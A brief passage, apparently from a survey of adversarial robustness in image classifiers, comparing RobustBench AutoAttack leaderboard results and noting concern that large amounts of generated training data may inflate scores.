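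These benchmark scores are well below those of the most robust networks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, allows any architecture, and Pan and Yao note that its leading entries increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. They warn that so much synthetic data can weaken the separation between training and test images and inflate the scores. On ImageNet at 4/255, the strongest network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues listed in 2024 was a large Swin Transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on attacked images. Its accuracy was 59.56% under AutoAttack and 78.53% on clean images.
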